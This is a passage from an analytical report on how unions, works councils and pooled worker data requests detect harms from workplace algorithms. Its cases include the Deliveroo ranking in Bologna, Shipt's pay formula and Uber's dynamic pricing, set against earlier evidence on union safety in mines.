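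The results fit this prediction. The table shows the main comparison, which adjusts for differences such as mine size, age and past injuries. It also shows a comparison within the mines that gained or lost a union during the period.

| Type of injury | Union mines compared with non-union mines | Same mine with a union compared with without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic, such as strains | 35% more | 38% more |
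| All injuries | 15% more | 21% more |
| Traumatic, such as fractures and amputations | 24% fewer | 10% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Deaths | 65% fewer | 62% fewer |

The second comparison removes permanent differences between mines, such as dangerous geology, but it covers only 164 mines. Morantz gives it little weight because more than half of these mines went through a major disruption, such as a change of owner or a sharp fall in production, around the time their union status changed. She relies on the main comparison and argues that it understates how much unions help, because dangerous mines are probably more likely to unionise. But she could not observe the miners' age or experience at each mine, which might explain some of the difference.

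A higher number of minor injuries in union mines could therefore reflect better detection. An employer or regulator who judged mines by total injuries would conclude that the union mines were more dangerous, even though fewer people died in them. Similarly, a workplace where representatives collect complaints about an algorithm may wrongly appear to have more problems than one where nobody collects complaints.

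The lower number of deaths does not show that unions found hazards first. Union committees in many of these mines could inspect on their own, accompany government inspectors and, in extreme cases, shut down a dangerous section. Their members had both information and considerable power, and either could have saved lives. The gap in traumatic injuries was small in the mid-1990s and grew to about a third from 1999 onwards. Morantz thinks this is most likely because the union needed years to train enough safety representatives, although the evidence for this is thin.

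British research looks more closely at who chooses the representatives. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) used a 1990 survey of manufacturing workplaces. Those with a joint safety committee whose worker members were all chosen by unions had roughly half the injury rate of those where managers alone decided on safety, a difference of about 5.7 injuries per 1,000 employees. *Trade Unions, Institutional Mediation and Industrial Safety* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2007) reanalysed the survey and also found an advantage for committees with union-chosen members.

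These differences are large, but the survey covered only one year and used injury figures from managers. Well-run firms may have both good committees and few accidents. But some firms may have set up a committee because they had many accidents, which would hide part of its benefit. Morantz notes that most studies of unions and accidents across industries, including British manufacturing, have not found a statistically significant reduction.

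Evidence from union elections is similarly uncertain. In the plants that Li and colleagues studied, the rate of injuries serious enough to cause absence, restricted work or a job transfer fell from 8.8 per 100 full-time workers in the year the union won to 5.7 five years later. But the rate also fell where the union lost. Employers may have improved safety to discourage another campaign, in which case the threat of a union mattered more than having one. Sojourner and Yang found that union wins had no significant effect on injuries, although OSHA's injury data are too incomplete to settle whether there is one.

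Outside inspectors may matter more where nobody inside can press for changes. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) report that inspections with penalties reduced injuries in smaller American factories in the 1990s, especially non-union ones with fewer than 100 workers. They found no effect in factories with more than 250 workers. People in larger or unionised factories may already have known about the hazards an inspector would find.

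### Information or power?

A union changes several things in a workplace at once. Morantz's *The Elusive Union Safety Effect*, an earlier review, lists telling workers about hazards, bargaining over safety and bringing in regulators among them. Union contracts also usually restrict dismissals, so members risk less by complaining. OSHA forbids retaliation against anyone who complains, but workers have only 30 days to report it.

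Close elections do not separate these effects, because a union win can bring all of them at once. Oregon provides a better test. In 1991 the state began to require safety committees in workplaces with and without unions, which gave many non-union workers a formal way to share information about hazards. Weil (1999) compared OSHA inspection records for the two years before and after. Enforcement became considerably stronger in the union workplaces and only slightly stronger in the others.

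This suggests that a committee does little to bring in inspectors unless its members also have a union's protection or expertise. The non-union committees may still have found hazards, but either persuaded managers to repair them without calling OSHA or been too afraid to report them. Inspection records would look the same in both cases.

*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) examines a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees the right to representation in company decision-making, often on the board. Comparing these firms with smaller ones before and after the law took effect, the paper finds no effect on how many workers quit, and at most small improvements in job security, health and pay. A 2008 reform that extended shop-floor representation to smaller firms had similarly limited effects. According to interviews and surveys, the representatives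 helped workers and employers share information but gave workers little additional power.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, studied a 1994 German reform. Stock corporations founded before a cut-off date still had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, while newer ones did not. The seats had little or no effect on wages, perhaps because shareholders kept the majority of votes.

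These studies make it less likely that representation alone greatly improves working conditions. They provide much less evidence about how soon workers discover hazards, because neither measured this and board members work far from hazards such as a broken machine guard. A representative could learn about a problem quickly and still fail to get it fixed, in which case data on wages or resignations would show no effect.

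Unions had a similarly mixed effect under the WARN Act, which requires employers to give notice of layoffs. In Weil's 2004 summary of earlier research, unionised workers were more likely to sue under the act, but their employers were no more likely than other employers to give the notice.

### What carries over to software

The evidence on complaints probably applies best to AI systems. A warehouse worker who reports a false record risks the same retaliation as one who reports a blocked fire exit, and a union contract offers similar protection in both cases. The law on AI notices rarely changes either the risk or the protection. Even a worker who receives an excellent explanation of a score may not complain if the manager who reads the complaint also decides on contract renewals.

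Problems with software are likely to be harder to find than problems with machines. Anyone who walks past a machine can see that its guard is missing, and a safety representative can check 50 machines in an afternoon. Problems with the software that flags Marta aren't visible on the shop floor, and a works council that toured the warehouse would find nothing wrong with the scanners. The closest equivalent to a safety inspection is access to the software's records for all workers and someone who can analyse them.

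Chemical hazards are a better comparison than missing guards because they can stay hidden for years. In 1977, men who made the pesticide DBCP at a factory in Lathrop, California, noticed that few of them had recently fathered children. Tests that their union helped to arrange found that many had few or no sperm. Each man could have attributed his infertility to chance, age or his wife's health. The men saw a pattern only when they compared their experiences, and they needed medical tests to confirm it. Experiments on animals had linked the chemical to testicular damage by 1961, at least 16 years before the workers discovered the harm.

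The older pickers in the warehouse would likewise need data on their colleagues to confirm a suspicion about the scanning target. Morantz's review mentions unions that used membership dues to run chemical laboratories or study suspected causes of cancer. A union could also hire a data analyst to investigate software. Unlike a chemist, who can test the air in a workshop, the analyst would usually depend on the employer for records.

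Safety law also requires a continuing count of harm across the whole workplace, which most AI notices lack. In the United States, the injury log records each serious case. An equivalent for the warehouse would list every flag, the reason for it and whether a manager later reversed it. The injury log is useful partly because people broadly agree on what a broken wrist is. They may disagree about whether a low score is an error, a fair judgement or discrimination, so a software log would need clearer rules about what to record.

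Complaints about software could also lead investigators to look in the wrong place. OSHA usually inspects only the conditions described in a complaint, according to testimony by Rabinowitz (2008) on the agency's enforcement. If an AI regulator did the same, it would examine Marta's two missing shifts and perhaps the returns desk, but it would have no reason to check the ages of the other 23 people with a flag.

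Some harms from software are physical, and existing safety systems could find those without any AI notice. If the scanning target made pickers work too fast, the injury log might show more back strains in the months after the launch. A safety representative could connect the strains to the software if they knew when it launched, but might blame the shelves if they had never heard of it.

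## What have unions and works councils found out about AI systems?

Unions and works councils have exposed a few harmful systems, but rarely by reading a notice from the employer. In the best-known case, against the food-delivery company Deliveroo in Italy, the unions learned of the problem from riders. Most of the other court cases were about employers giving representatives too little information, or giving it too late. Representatives have also negotiated limits on software before it could do harm, although the research on this is mostly case studies.

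### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book their working hours in a calendar that opened every Monday for the following week. The company scored each rider on reliability and participation, and riders with better scores got into the calendar earlier. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. Participation depended on how often the rider was available between eight and ten on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings, when demand was highest. The last column of the table gives the hours that Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, said he could usually book from each group.

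| Calendar opens | Riders admitted | Hours Prisco could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Best 15% | Up to about 40 |
| 15:00 | Next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | 1 or 2, sometimes none |

Deliveroo's only witness agreed that riders in the first group had more choice. Prisco also testified that some late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81%, which moved him from the second group to the third.

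Riders lost points for missing a session whether they were on strike, were ill or had overslept. The app checked each rider's location, so riders could not protect their scores by logging in from home. Deliveroo never disclosed the exact formula. But if reliability was the share of booked sessions that a rider attended, missing one session in 20 would lower the score by five points, as much as Prisco lost. One day on strike could therefore deprive a rider of most of a later week's work.

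Riders had plenty of individual notice. Every Sunday afternoon their phones showed when they could book sessions, and the company's website explained that missing a booked session would lower their score. *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo* (Fassina, 2021) reports that some riders noticed that the system penalised absences, including strikes, and compared their observations with rider delegates. Fassina runs the legal office of the CGIL, the confederation whose local unions brought the case, so this is one side's account. A union official, Silvia Simoncini, also testified that whenever the unions proposed a strike, riders objected that they would lose future work as well as the day's pay.

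This was a single-case harm, since each rider could see their own score fall after an absence. The unions heard the same objection from many riders, knew that the law protects strikes, and could sue without naming an individual victim. No law at the time specifically required Deliveroo to describe the system to the unions. A description might have exposed the problem before the launch, even without any results, because a union official would probably have noticed immediately that the rule made no exception for strikes. By contrast, nothing in the description of the invented warehouse's scanning target suggests that older workers will do worse.

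The unions sued on 16 December 2019. Deliveroo replied that booking was optional, and that a rider could either cancel in advance or log in and decline every order. The judge was not persuaded, because few hours might be left for riders who had not booked, logging in meant travelling to the work zone, and cancelling in advance would let the company replace the strikers. Deliveroo also argued that its system took no account of why riders were absent, and that this was appropriate for self-employed people. But its witness admitted that staff corrected scores after certain accidents and technical failures, so the company could take account of reasons when it wanted to.

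On 31 December 2020, the Bologna court held that the booking system was indirectly discriminatory because a seemingly neutral rule put strikers at a particular disadvantage. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) calls this probably the first European decision on algorithmic discrimination. The judge relied on testimony and documents rather than on a count of penalised strikers.

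The unions won without seeing how the software calculated the scores. Gaudio (2024), in *Litigating the Algorithmic Boss in the EU*, explains that they only had to establish facts that suggested discrimination. Deliveroo then had to disprove it or justify the difference in treatment, and did neither. Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) and Fassina both call the discriminatory algorithm Frank, which may be wrong, because Deliveroo told the court that Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with the scores.

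The unions said Deliveroo introduced the ranking around the time of the riders' first strikes, in 2017 and 2018. The company stopped using scores for bookings on 2 November 2020. If the unions' dates are right, the system ran for at least 22 months and possibly more than three years. Its detection time is unknown, because the date of the first conversation in which a rider connected a lost shift with the score isn't in the testimony. The unions had recognised the harm by the time they sued, and correction took another ten and a half months. Deliveroo never conceded that it made the change because of the lawsuit. Because the system had already ended, the judge ordered the company to publish the decision and pay the unions €50,000.

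### Italian unions that sued for information

Since 2022, Italian employers have had to describe certain automated systems to unions as well as to workers, and unions have sued platforms that withheld the information. *Algorithmic transparency, union information rights and strategic litigation* (Maraga, 2025) discusses two decisions from Palermo, in April and June 2023, and one from Turin in August 2023. The courts treated a failure to inform the union as anti-union conduct. This lets a union use a special procedure against employers who obstruct its work, without having to find a worker whom the software has harmed.

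The Turin court held that an employer must inform the union even if it has already informed the workers. It also interpreted "fully automated" to include systems in which a human intervenes only occasionally and without really affecting the outcome. This reading would make it harder for the warehouse owner to avoid the Italian rules by pointing to a manager who usually confirms the software's flags. The court confirmed its decision in March 2024.

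These disputes were about notice, so the rulings don't show that the platforms' software harmed anyone. They gave the unions a right to material in which they might find a harm. Carinci's *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano* discusses a later Palermo ruling, from 17 November 2023, on potential discrimination on several grounds. That case would be a better example than Bologna of collective notice revealing a harm if the unions relied on information they had won under the 2022 rules, but the order of the dates alone doesn't establish that they did.

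Maraga sees the lack of consultation as the main weakness of the Italian rules. A union can obtain a description of the software and find a problem, but the rules don't entitle it to meet the employer to discuss it.

### Suspended tools in France and ChatGPT in Hamburg

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult an elected staff committee before they introduce new technology, and in 2025 courts enforced this requirement by suspending AI tools. In February the court in Nanterre suspended several AI applications that a company had started piloting before its committee had given an opinion. The company described the pilot as an experiment, but the court found that the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part. The suspension was to last until the consultation was complete. A court in Créteil ordered a similar suspension in July.

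These disputes were also about notice and consultation, since the committees did not have to prove that a tool was harmful. The suspensions may have prevented harm, but it is difficult to know, because the tools had no effects to examine while they were not in use.

A pilot is also the first chance to see how a system treats people. If a court had stopped the warehouse software before launch, the works council would never have seen the table that showed the age gap. A council that worries about pattern harm might do better to agree to a short pilot in which the employer counts outcomes for each group and nobody loses work or pay because of a score.

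In January 2024, the labour court in Hamburg, Germany, rejected a works council's objection to the use of ChatGPT. A manufacturer had allowed employees to use the chatbot for work and published rules on the company intranet. Employees opened it in a web browser with their private accounts. The works council for the corporate group asked the court to stop this use until the employer had obtained the council's consent.

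The court refused to let the works council block ChatGPT. The provider records what users do, but the employer had no access to those records and so could not use them to monitor anyone. The court also regarded the employer's rules for using ChatGPT as instructions about how to do the work, which do not need a works council's consent. The main dispute was over whether the council could block a tool it already knew about, and notice neither revealed nor prevented a harm.

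The Hamburg ruling probably doesn't help an employer whose software gives managers a score for each worker, or one that provides a company chatbot and can read the logs. A German works council can withhold consent, though only on certain subjects, while a French committee's opinion does not bind the employer. It is a little surprising, then, that the weaker French right covered the tools in Nanterre when the German right did not cover the private accounts in Hamburg.

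### Whom do employers consult?

Court cases are a poor guide to ordinary practice because they start after relations have broken down. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, from drawing up schedules to punishing poor performance. The OECD's summary of the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of American firms had adopted at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

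These figures are high partly because they count any firm that uses software to record working time, whether or not the software involves AI. A study for the European Parliament, EPRS (2025), compares several surveys and recommends caution. In one, algorithmic management affected 42.3% of workers in the EU, while in another, only 14.5% of firms used it. The surveys used different questions and respondents, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other.

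The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that 63% of firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers or their representatives about the tools, but that they mainly consulted managers. TUAC represents unions and has an interest in this conclusion, but the figure comes from employers. A manager who helps choose a scoring tool may know a lot about it, but is less likely than the people it scores to notice that it is unfair.

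Nearly two-thirds of the managers whose firms used the tools had at least one concern about them. For example, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not easily follow the software's logic. A works council that asks one of these managers for an explanation may not get a useful answer, even if the manager is trying to help.

Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits, a complaint channel or consultation. The OECD notes that more research is needed on how well such measures work. The survey indicates how many employers say they consult, but not how often consultation uncovers a harm.

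### Software that scores call-centre workers

Call centres have measured their staff closely for decades. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work*, a case study of call-centre software in Europe, describes employers recording calls and other activities to the second and using the data to rate, rank and discipline workers. AI can also score workers' words and tone of voice. According to TUAC, 55% of American firms in the OECD survey monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

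Call scores can cause both kinds of harm. A worker who receives the transcript can see that the software misheard a sentence and marked them down for it. But if the software mishears people with one accent more often, somebody has to compare scores across the workforce to find out. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has since improved greatly, so these rates are out of date, but a union with access to the scores could make the same comparison for a current system.

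Workers may not blame the software for problems at work. *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work* (2026), which draws on interviews with 34 call-centre workers, found that they tended to attribute their experience of algorithmic management to the way the company was organised, relations at work and the wider economy. They may well be right, since managers choose the targets. But a representative who hears ten complaints about an unreasonable supervisor may not think to ask which program produces the supervisor's figures.

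Complaints about working conditions can still be a useful warning, because workers can notice extra work without inspecting the software. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports on a Korean study which found that AI had worsened conditions in call centres and increased emotional labour, the effort of controlling one's feelings in front of customers. One worker described spending an extra hour working after shifts since the employer introduced AI.

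Unions have sometimes managed to limit these systems. In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady compare call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Representatives at both companies used their existing rights to protect workers' privacy. Doellgast told Greco (2023) that legal rights are crucial to giving workers a say over technology, but that countries can provide this in different ways. Gaudio reports from the same research that unions in Norway complained to the data protection authority, which found that an algorithmic management system violated workers' data protection rights.

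The Norwegian case is one of the clearer examples outside platform work of unions getting an authority to confirm a harm. It concerned a breach of data protection rules, which can be visible from a description of what a system collects, so the case does not show that unions can find unequal results.

### Redesigning a system in three German firms

Representatives who get involved early enough may be able to change a system rather than complain about it later. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) tested this with a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers could alter in ways that affected both productivity and job quality.

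Workers, managers and works council members then discussed the design and agreed on a version that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. This is encouraging, because employers often assume that they must give up one for the other. The simulation was also more useful to the works council than a written description, since people could try a design before anyone had to work under it.

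"Win-win" overstates the result, however. The participants judged that the agreed design would preserve productivity, but the firms did not run it for a year and measure their output. All three firms were German manufacturers that had works councils and were willing to take part in research on consultation. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other industries and countries.

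The participants discussed effects they could experience or that the researchers had built into the simulation, so the study also didn't test detection. A fairer test for oversight would hide a fault in the system, such as a target that disadvantages older workers, and measure how long a works council and a group of individual workers each take to find it.

### Late notice, secrecy and a lack of expertise

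Representatives outside a laboratory often hear about a system only after the employer has signed the contract. By then, changing the system costs the employer money, and the vendor may refuse to change it for a single customer. Notice of later updates can also be too short. According to Maraga, the Italian rules require employers to give only 24 hours' notice of changes. A union could hardly find an expert in that time, let alone study a revised scoring model.

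Another difficulty arises when a multinational company chooses its software in one country and uses it in several. A local works council may have a clear right to answers, but the local manager may never have seen the vendor's documents. *Do Androids Dream of Information and Consultation?* draws on a study comparing the information and consultation rights of cross-border digital workers in 15 European countries. It examines how far employers have to inform and consult representatives about algorithmic management, and how unions and employers have reacted. A legal comparison can show who has a right to information, but not what they learn by using it.

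Secrecy takes several forms that need different remedies. Gaudio distinguishes legal secrecy, such as trade secrets and software developers' confidentiality duties, from the fact that most people cannot read code. Some machine-learning systems are also too complex for even a specialist to explain. A court order can overcome legal secrecy, and an expert can help people who cannot read code. When a system is too complex to explain, studying its results is probably more productive than continuing to ask for a better explanation.

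Under European discrimination law, secrecy can count against an employer. In 1989, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a pay system at the Danish company Danfoss that employees could not understand. It held that once a woman showed that women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. Gaudio adds that, under a 2012 ruling, refusing to give any access to information can also help establish a presumption of discrimination.

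These rulings help people who already suspect something. In Bologna the riders had seen their scores fall, and the Danfoss case included a comparison of average pay. The older pickers in the warehouse would need a similar comparison to shift the burden of proof to the owner, but the owner holds the figures.

Confidentiality duties can also prevent representatives from checking what they read against what workers experience. The unions in Bologna learned about the ranking through open conversations with riders. If Deliveroo had given them the scoring rules in confidence, they might have understood the formula sooner but been unable to ask riders how it worked in practice. A duty that covers the source code would do much less damage than one that covers the software's effects on staff.

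### Paid experts and technology agreements

One common remedy is to let representatives bring in an expert. A 2021 German law made this easier for works councils. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) cites it as a good example and argues that representatives need technical support to examine data sources and performance metrics, because employers should not be the only ones to assess the risks of their own systems. In France, a staff committee can appoint an expert when the employer introduces new technology. The employer normally pays 80% of the cost and the committee the rest.

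There is much less evidence on what the experts find. A good test would compare how quickly similar workplaces with and without an expert recognised a fault, but nobody seems to have done this. Experts plausibly help a lot with technical documents, but they probably help less when the employer provides no results.

The timing of the expert's work matters too. If an expert spends six weeks on the warehouse software before launch and finds nothing wrong, but the vendor changes the scoring model in April, the report then describes a system the owner no longer uses. For the same money, the works council might learn more from two days of an expert's time every quarter, when the new table of flags arrives.

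Unions have also tried to develop their own expertise. In the early 1970s the Norwegian metalworkers' union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study the systems employers were introducing in its members' factories. This led to agreements under which workers could elect a representative for computer systems. Such a representative can follow a system for years and talk to colleagues every day, which an outside consultant usually cannot.

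A technology agreement is a contract between an employer and worker representatives on how the employer may use a system. It can set rules for later changes, limit the data the employer collects or ban certain uses. Italian unions have negotiated agreements on workplace monitoring for decades, and Maraga mentions some that forbid the employer to use the recordings to discipline workers. In December 2021 the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with two Spanish unions that set up a joint committee on its algorithm. Such a committee gives representatives regular chances to ask questions, unlike a single notice before the launch.

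*Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) follows the negotiations over a system that tracked workers' movements at a logistics company. The process had three phases, in which the participants set the system's goals, produced the data and decided how to use them. Process engineers and data scientists took part alongside managers, workers and their representatives. Krzywdzinski concludes that conventional companies can automate management decisions only within narrow limits, because more groups have to agree than at a platform company.

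According to TUAC, there is also evidence from the Nordic countries that algorithmic management damages working conditions less where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. Both findings suggest that negotiation can prevent harm. But they come from places where representatives already had some power, so a weak union that signed the same agreement might not get the same result. An interview published by the DeGroote School of Business in Canada describes a positive union effect in call centres, but union power has declined even there.

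Agreements that protect privacy can make discrimination harder to find. If the warehouse's works council had persuaded the owner to keep only team averages and delete the individual scores, managers could no longer have used the software to pick out Marta, but nobody could have discovered the age gap either. An agreement can avoid this conflict by keeping individual records away from line managers and requiring the employer to count outcomes by age, sex and contract before deleting the records.

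## Can individuals pool what they are told?

Workers without a representative can try to combine their own records into a table of results. A few groups have done so and found changes in pay that no member could have seen alone. They found them between eight months and more than two years after the changes took place. Each group also needed an organisation to recruit people, obtain their records and make the records comparable. A law can instead require every individual notice to go to a public database. This is much faster, but the European Union's database of this kind leaves out most of what would reveal unfair treatment.

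### From one file to a dataset

Under the GDPR, Marta could request a copy of her own scans, shifts and scores. To find the warehouse's age gap, someone would need the same records from many pickers, older and younger, flagged and unflagged.

An organiser first has to recruit these people, then file the requests or help people file their own. The employer normally has a month to answer and can take two more if a request is complex. The replies arrive at different times and often in different formats, so somebody has to combine them into one table, with a row for each shift or trip, before anyone can compare results.

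Cleaning the data can take longer than comparing it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ride-hailing company Uber typically answers a worker's data request with 40 to 45 files, about 35 of which are tables from different parts of its systems. Workers can skip the request if their app already shows them what they need, as it did at the American grocery-delivery company Shipt.

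### Shipt's new pay formula

Until 2020 Shipt paid its delivery workers, known as shoppers, $5 an order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods, so a $50 order paid $8.75 before tips. Early that year Shipt began moving some shoppers to an unpublished formula. The company said that average pay stayed about the same or rose slightly, but many shoppers complained that they were earning less.

Organisers collected screenshots of shoppers' pay histories and typed the figures into a spreadsheet, which took many hours. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe the chatbot that replaced the typing. From mid-July, shoppers could text their screenshots to the bot, which extracted the figures and sent each shopper an analysis of their pay. Because Shipt's old pay formula was public, the researchers could calculate what Shipt would have paid under it for each order. If the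 actual pay was different, they knew Shipt had used the new formula.

In the study, 41% of participants earned less under the new formula, although average pay rose by 57 cents an order. Half of them lost at least 10%, and the same people tended to lose week after week. A shopper could have calculated their own loss, but could not have learned from their own receipts that Shipt's statement about average pay was true even though two in five participants earned less.

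The first participants moved to the new formula in February 2020. Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020) made the results public on 15 October, about eight months later and, by its account, two weeks after Shipt finished the change.

Sources differ on the number of participants. Coworker.org, a non-profit that supported the organisers, gives 213. Calacci and Pentland received orders from 201 shoppers and analysed 140 of them, after removing screenshots that the software had misread (for example, by turning $16 into $6) and people with fewer than ten orders. A write-up by the MIT Media Lab has the same 41% but mentions only 94 shoppers, so the percentage first published may be based on fewer than 213 people.

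The screenshots also contained nothing about who the shoppers were, so the researchers could not test whether pay cuts were linked to age, sex or race. They found no link between pay cuts and the state where people worked.

### The requests to Uber and Ola

James Farrar, a former Uber driver in Britain, learned the value of such records when he sued the company in 2016 for the rights of a worker. Dubal (2025) recounts in *Data Laws at Work* how Uber used Farrar's own data to argue that he was free to behave like a small business. The company's figures showed that in one week he had worked 91 hours and refused 60% of the trips he was offered. Farrar later founded Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that files access requests for platform workers.

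In June 2020 the organisation and a drivers' union made requests on behalf of three drivers whom the ride-hailing company Ola had dismissed, asking for trip records and for the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that Ola used. Uber drivers made similar requests, some about pay and the allocation of trips, others about dismissals for alleged fraud. Dubal counts eight Uber drivers, while the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre counts six in the case about data and four in the case about dismissals. Including the three Ola drivers, the total is 11 people by Dubal's count and 13 by the Centre's.

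In 2021 a Dutch court gave the drivers only part of what they wanted. It told them to make more specific requests, which is hard for someone who has never seen the company's files. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the court also let Uber blur the start and end points of trips to protect passengers.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers on 4 April 2023. It held that the systems for setting pay and allocating trips significantly affected drivers, and it rejected the companies' claims of trade secrecy. Ola had to explain its most important criteria and their role in the decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court did not accept PDF files from Uber as machine-readable data. Tables in PDF files are difficult to combine, which makes it harder for drivers to pool their data.

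The ruling against Ola came 34 months after the requests. The delay cannot be measured from a change in the software, because the drivers were challenging dismissals and existing systems rather than a new formula. Even then, the companies did not fully explain themselves. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay dismissed drivers €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In January 2025 Dubal wrote that Uber had still not given drivers adequate information about pay and allocation, and quoted an advocate who called Ola's data "horse shit".

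Thirteen people are far too few to show how software treats different groups. No single driver could have seen that others had also received vague answers, which made it unlikely that the problem was a mistake in one file. The drivers gained less from combining their data than from sharing lawyers and an organisation that could keep going for three years.

### Uber drivers before and after dynamic pricing

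Worker Info Exchange kept filing requests and eventually had enough replies for a real comparison. Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024 to find out what had happened when Uber introduced dynamic pricing.

Uber's fares used to depend on time and distance, and Uber took a fixed share, most recently 25%. From February 2023 in London, and across the UK by that summer, software set the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber also removed the fare from drivers' weekly earnings reports. At a workshop a few months later, drivers already suspected that Uber was taking more. One had asked a passenger, who had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber has since forbidden drivers to ask passengers what they paid.

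The replies to access requests still included the fares, which showed that Uber's average share was 25%, as the company maintained. But the median driver now lost 29% of the fare to Uber, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. Its share was highest on the most expensive trips. Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less an hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

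A driver with enough skill could have calculated Uber's share from their own file. But nobody could have told from one file whether a bad year was due to the season, the driver's choice of trips or something that affected most drivers. It also took many files to see that the drivers who gained and those who lost had earned similar amounts before the change.

The team presented its findings in June 2025, 28 months after dynamic pricing began in London. The first warning came much earlier, no later than the drivers' suspicions in 2023. The delay may have been longer, since Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a campaign page for a lawsuit against Uber, says that the company's share began to vary in 2022.

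A gap in the data makes this hard to check. One field in Uber's files contained the passenger's fare until February 2022, then something else for a year, while Uber was changing its payment terms after a Supreme Court ruling. The researchers therefore have no figures for Uber's share in the year just before dynamic pricing. The files also had no trip number linking each fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers had to match them by time.

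The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may all have changed in the same period. The evidence about Uber's varying share is stronger, because the new pricing system sets that share directly.

### What volunteers can and cannot show

Both pay studies relied on volunteers, and people who had lost money had more reason to volunteer. If Shipt shoppers whose pay was cut were twice as likely to take part as other shoppers, the study would have shown 41% with a pay cut when the true figure was 26%.

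Bias in who takes part can affect how common a harm seems, but it can't create the individual losses. Calacci and Pentland compared each shopper's pay with what the same shopper would have earned for the same orders. About 57 of the 140 lost money, regardless of who didn't take part. This evidence may be enough for a works council or a regulator to decide whether to investigate, but not to calculate compensation for the entire workforce or to compare groups that had different reasons to join.

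The 258 Uber drivers were about one in 400 of Uber's UK drivers. They were somewhat younger than London's licensed private-hire drivers, and all had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices. The comparison of 114 drivers also leaves out anyone who stopped driving during the two years, perhaps including some who had lost the most.

Another limitation is that pooling usually depends on an outside organiser. Binns and colleagues say that their study would have been impossible without Worker Info Exchange's long effort to mobilise drivers, press Uber for replies and look after the data. When Calacci and Pentland published their article, no group of workers had used their tool without help from researchers. Such an organiser resembles a workers' representative, but nobody has elected it and the employer has no duty to inform it directly.

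Such a body may also have a stake in the result. Worker Info Exchange uses the Oxford findings in its campaigns, so it helps that the researchers published their code and data for others to check.

### Does finding the harm change anything?

Dubal, a law professor who studies platform work, argues that rights to information do not stop the harm. The drivers won in Amsterdam but could not use the victory to stop arbitrary dismissals or unpredictable pay. She thinks European data laws treat workers too much like consumers. A worker depends on the employer for a living and needs a secure job and wage more than an explanation.

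She also argues that an explanation soon goes out of date, because the software evaluates workers relative to one another and the company can change its rules at any time. Ola's rules on pay and dismissal had changed in the three years between the requests and the ruling. And much of what workers might discover is legal. A company can generally pay two people different amounts for the same work if both receive the minimum wage and the difference does not disadvantage a protected group. Dubal would therefore ban the use of automated systems to set wages or dismiss workers.

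Most of this argument concerns correction, and it is persuasive on that subject. The point about changing rules also bears on detection, but it applies more to descriptions of a system than to records of its results. An explanation of Ola's 2020 scoring was of little use in 2023, but a record of what drivers earned in 2020 is still evidence of how the system affected them.

Pooled records have since become evidence in a much larger lawsuit. In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International, a Dutch foundation, filed a collective action in Amsterdam for Uber drivers in seven European countries (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The foundation wants Uber to stop using fully automated systems to set pay and allocate trips, and to compensate drivers.

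The foundation's case for compensation rests partly on access requests. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, the consultancy Oxera used trip data from these requests to estimate drivers' losses. In the Dutch dataset, 48% of drivers earned less an hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British dataset, the figures were 66.7% and £5,337. These are one side's preliminary estimates, based on drivers who volunteered their data, and the court has not ruled on them. But the foundation could hardly have estimated the losses without the pooled records.

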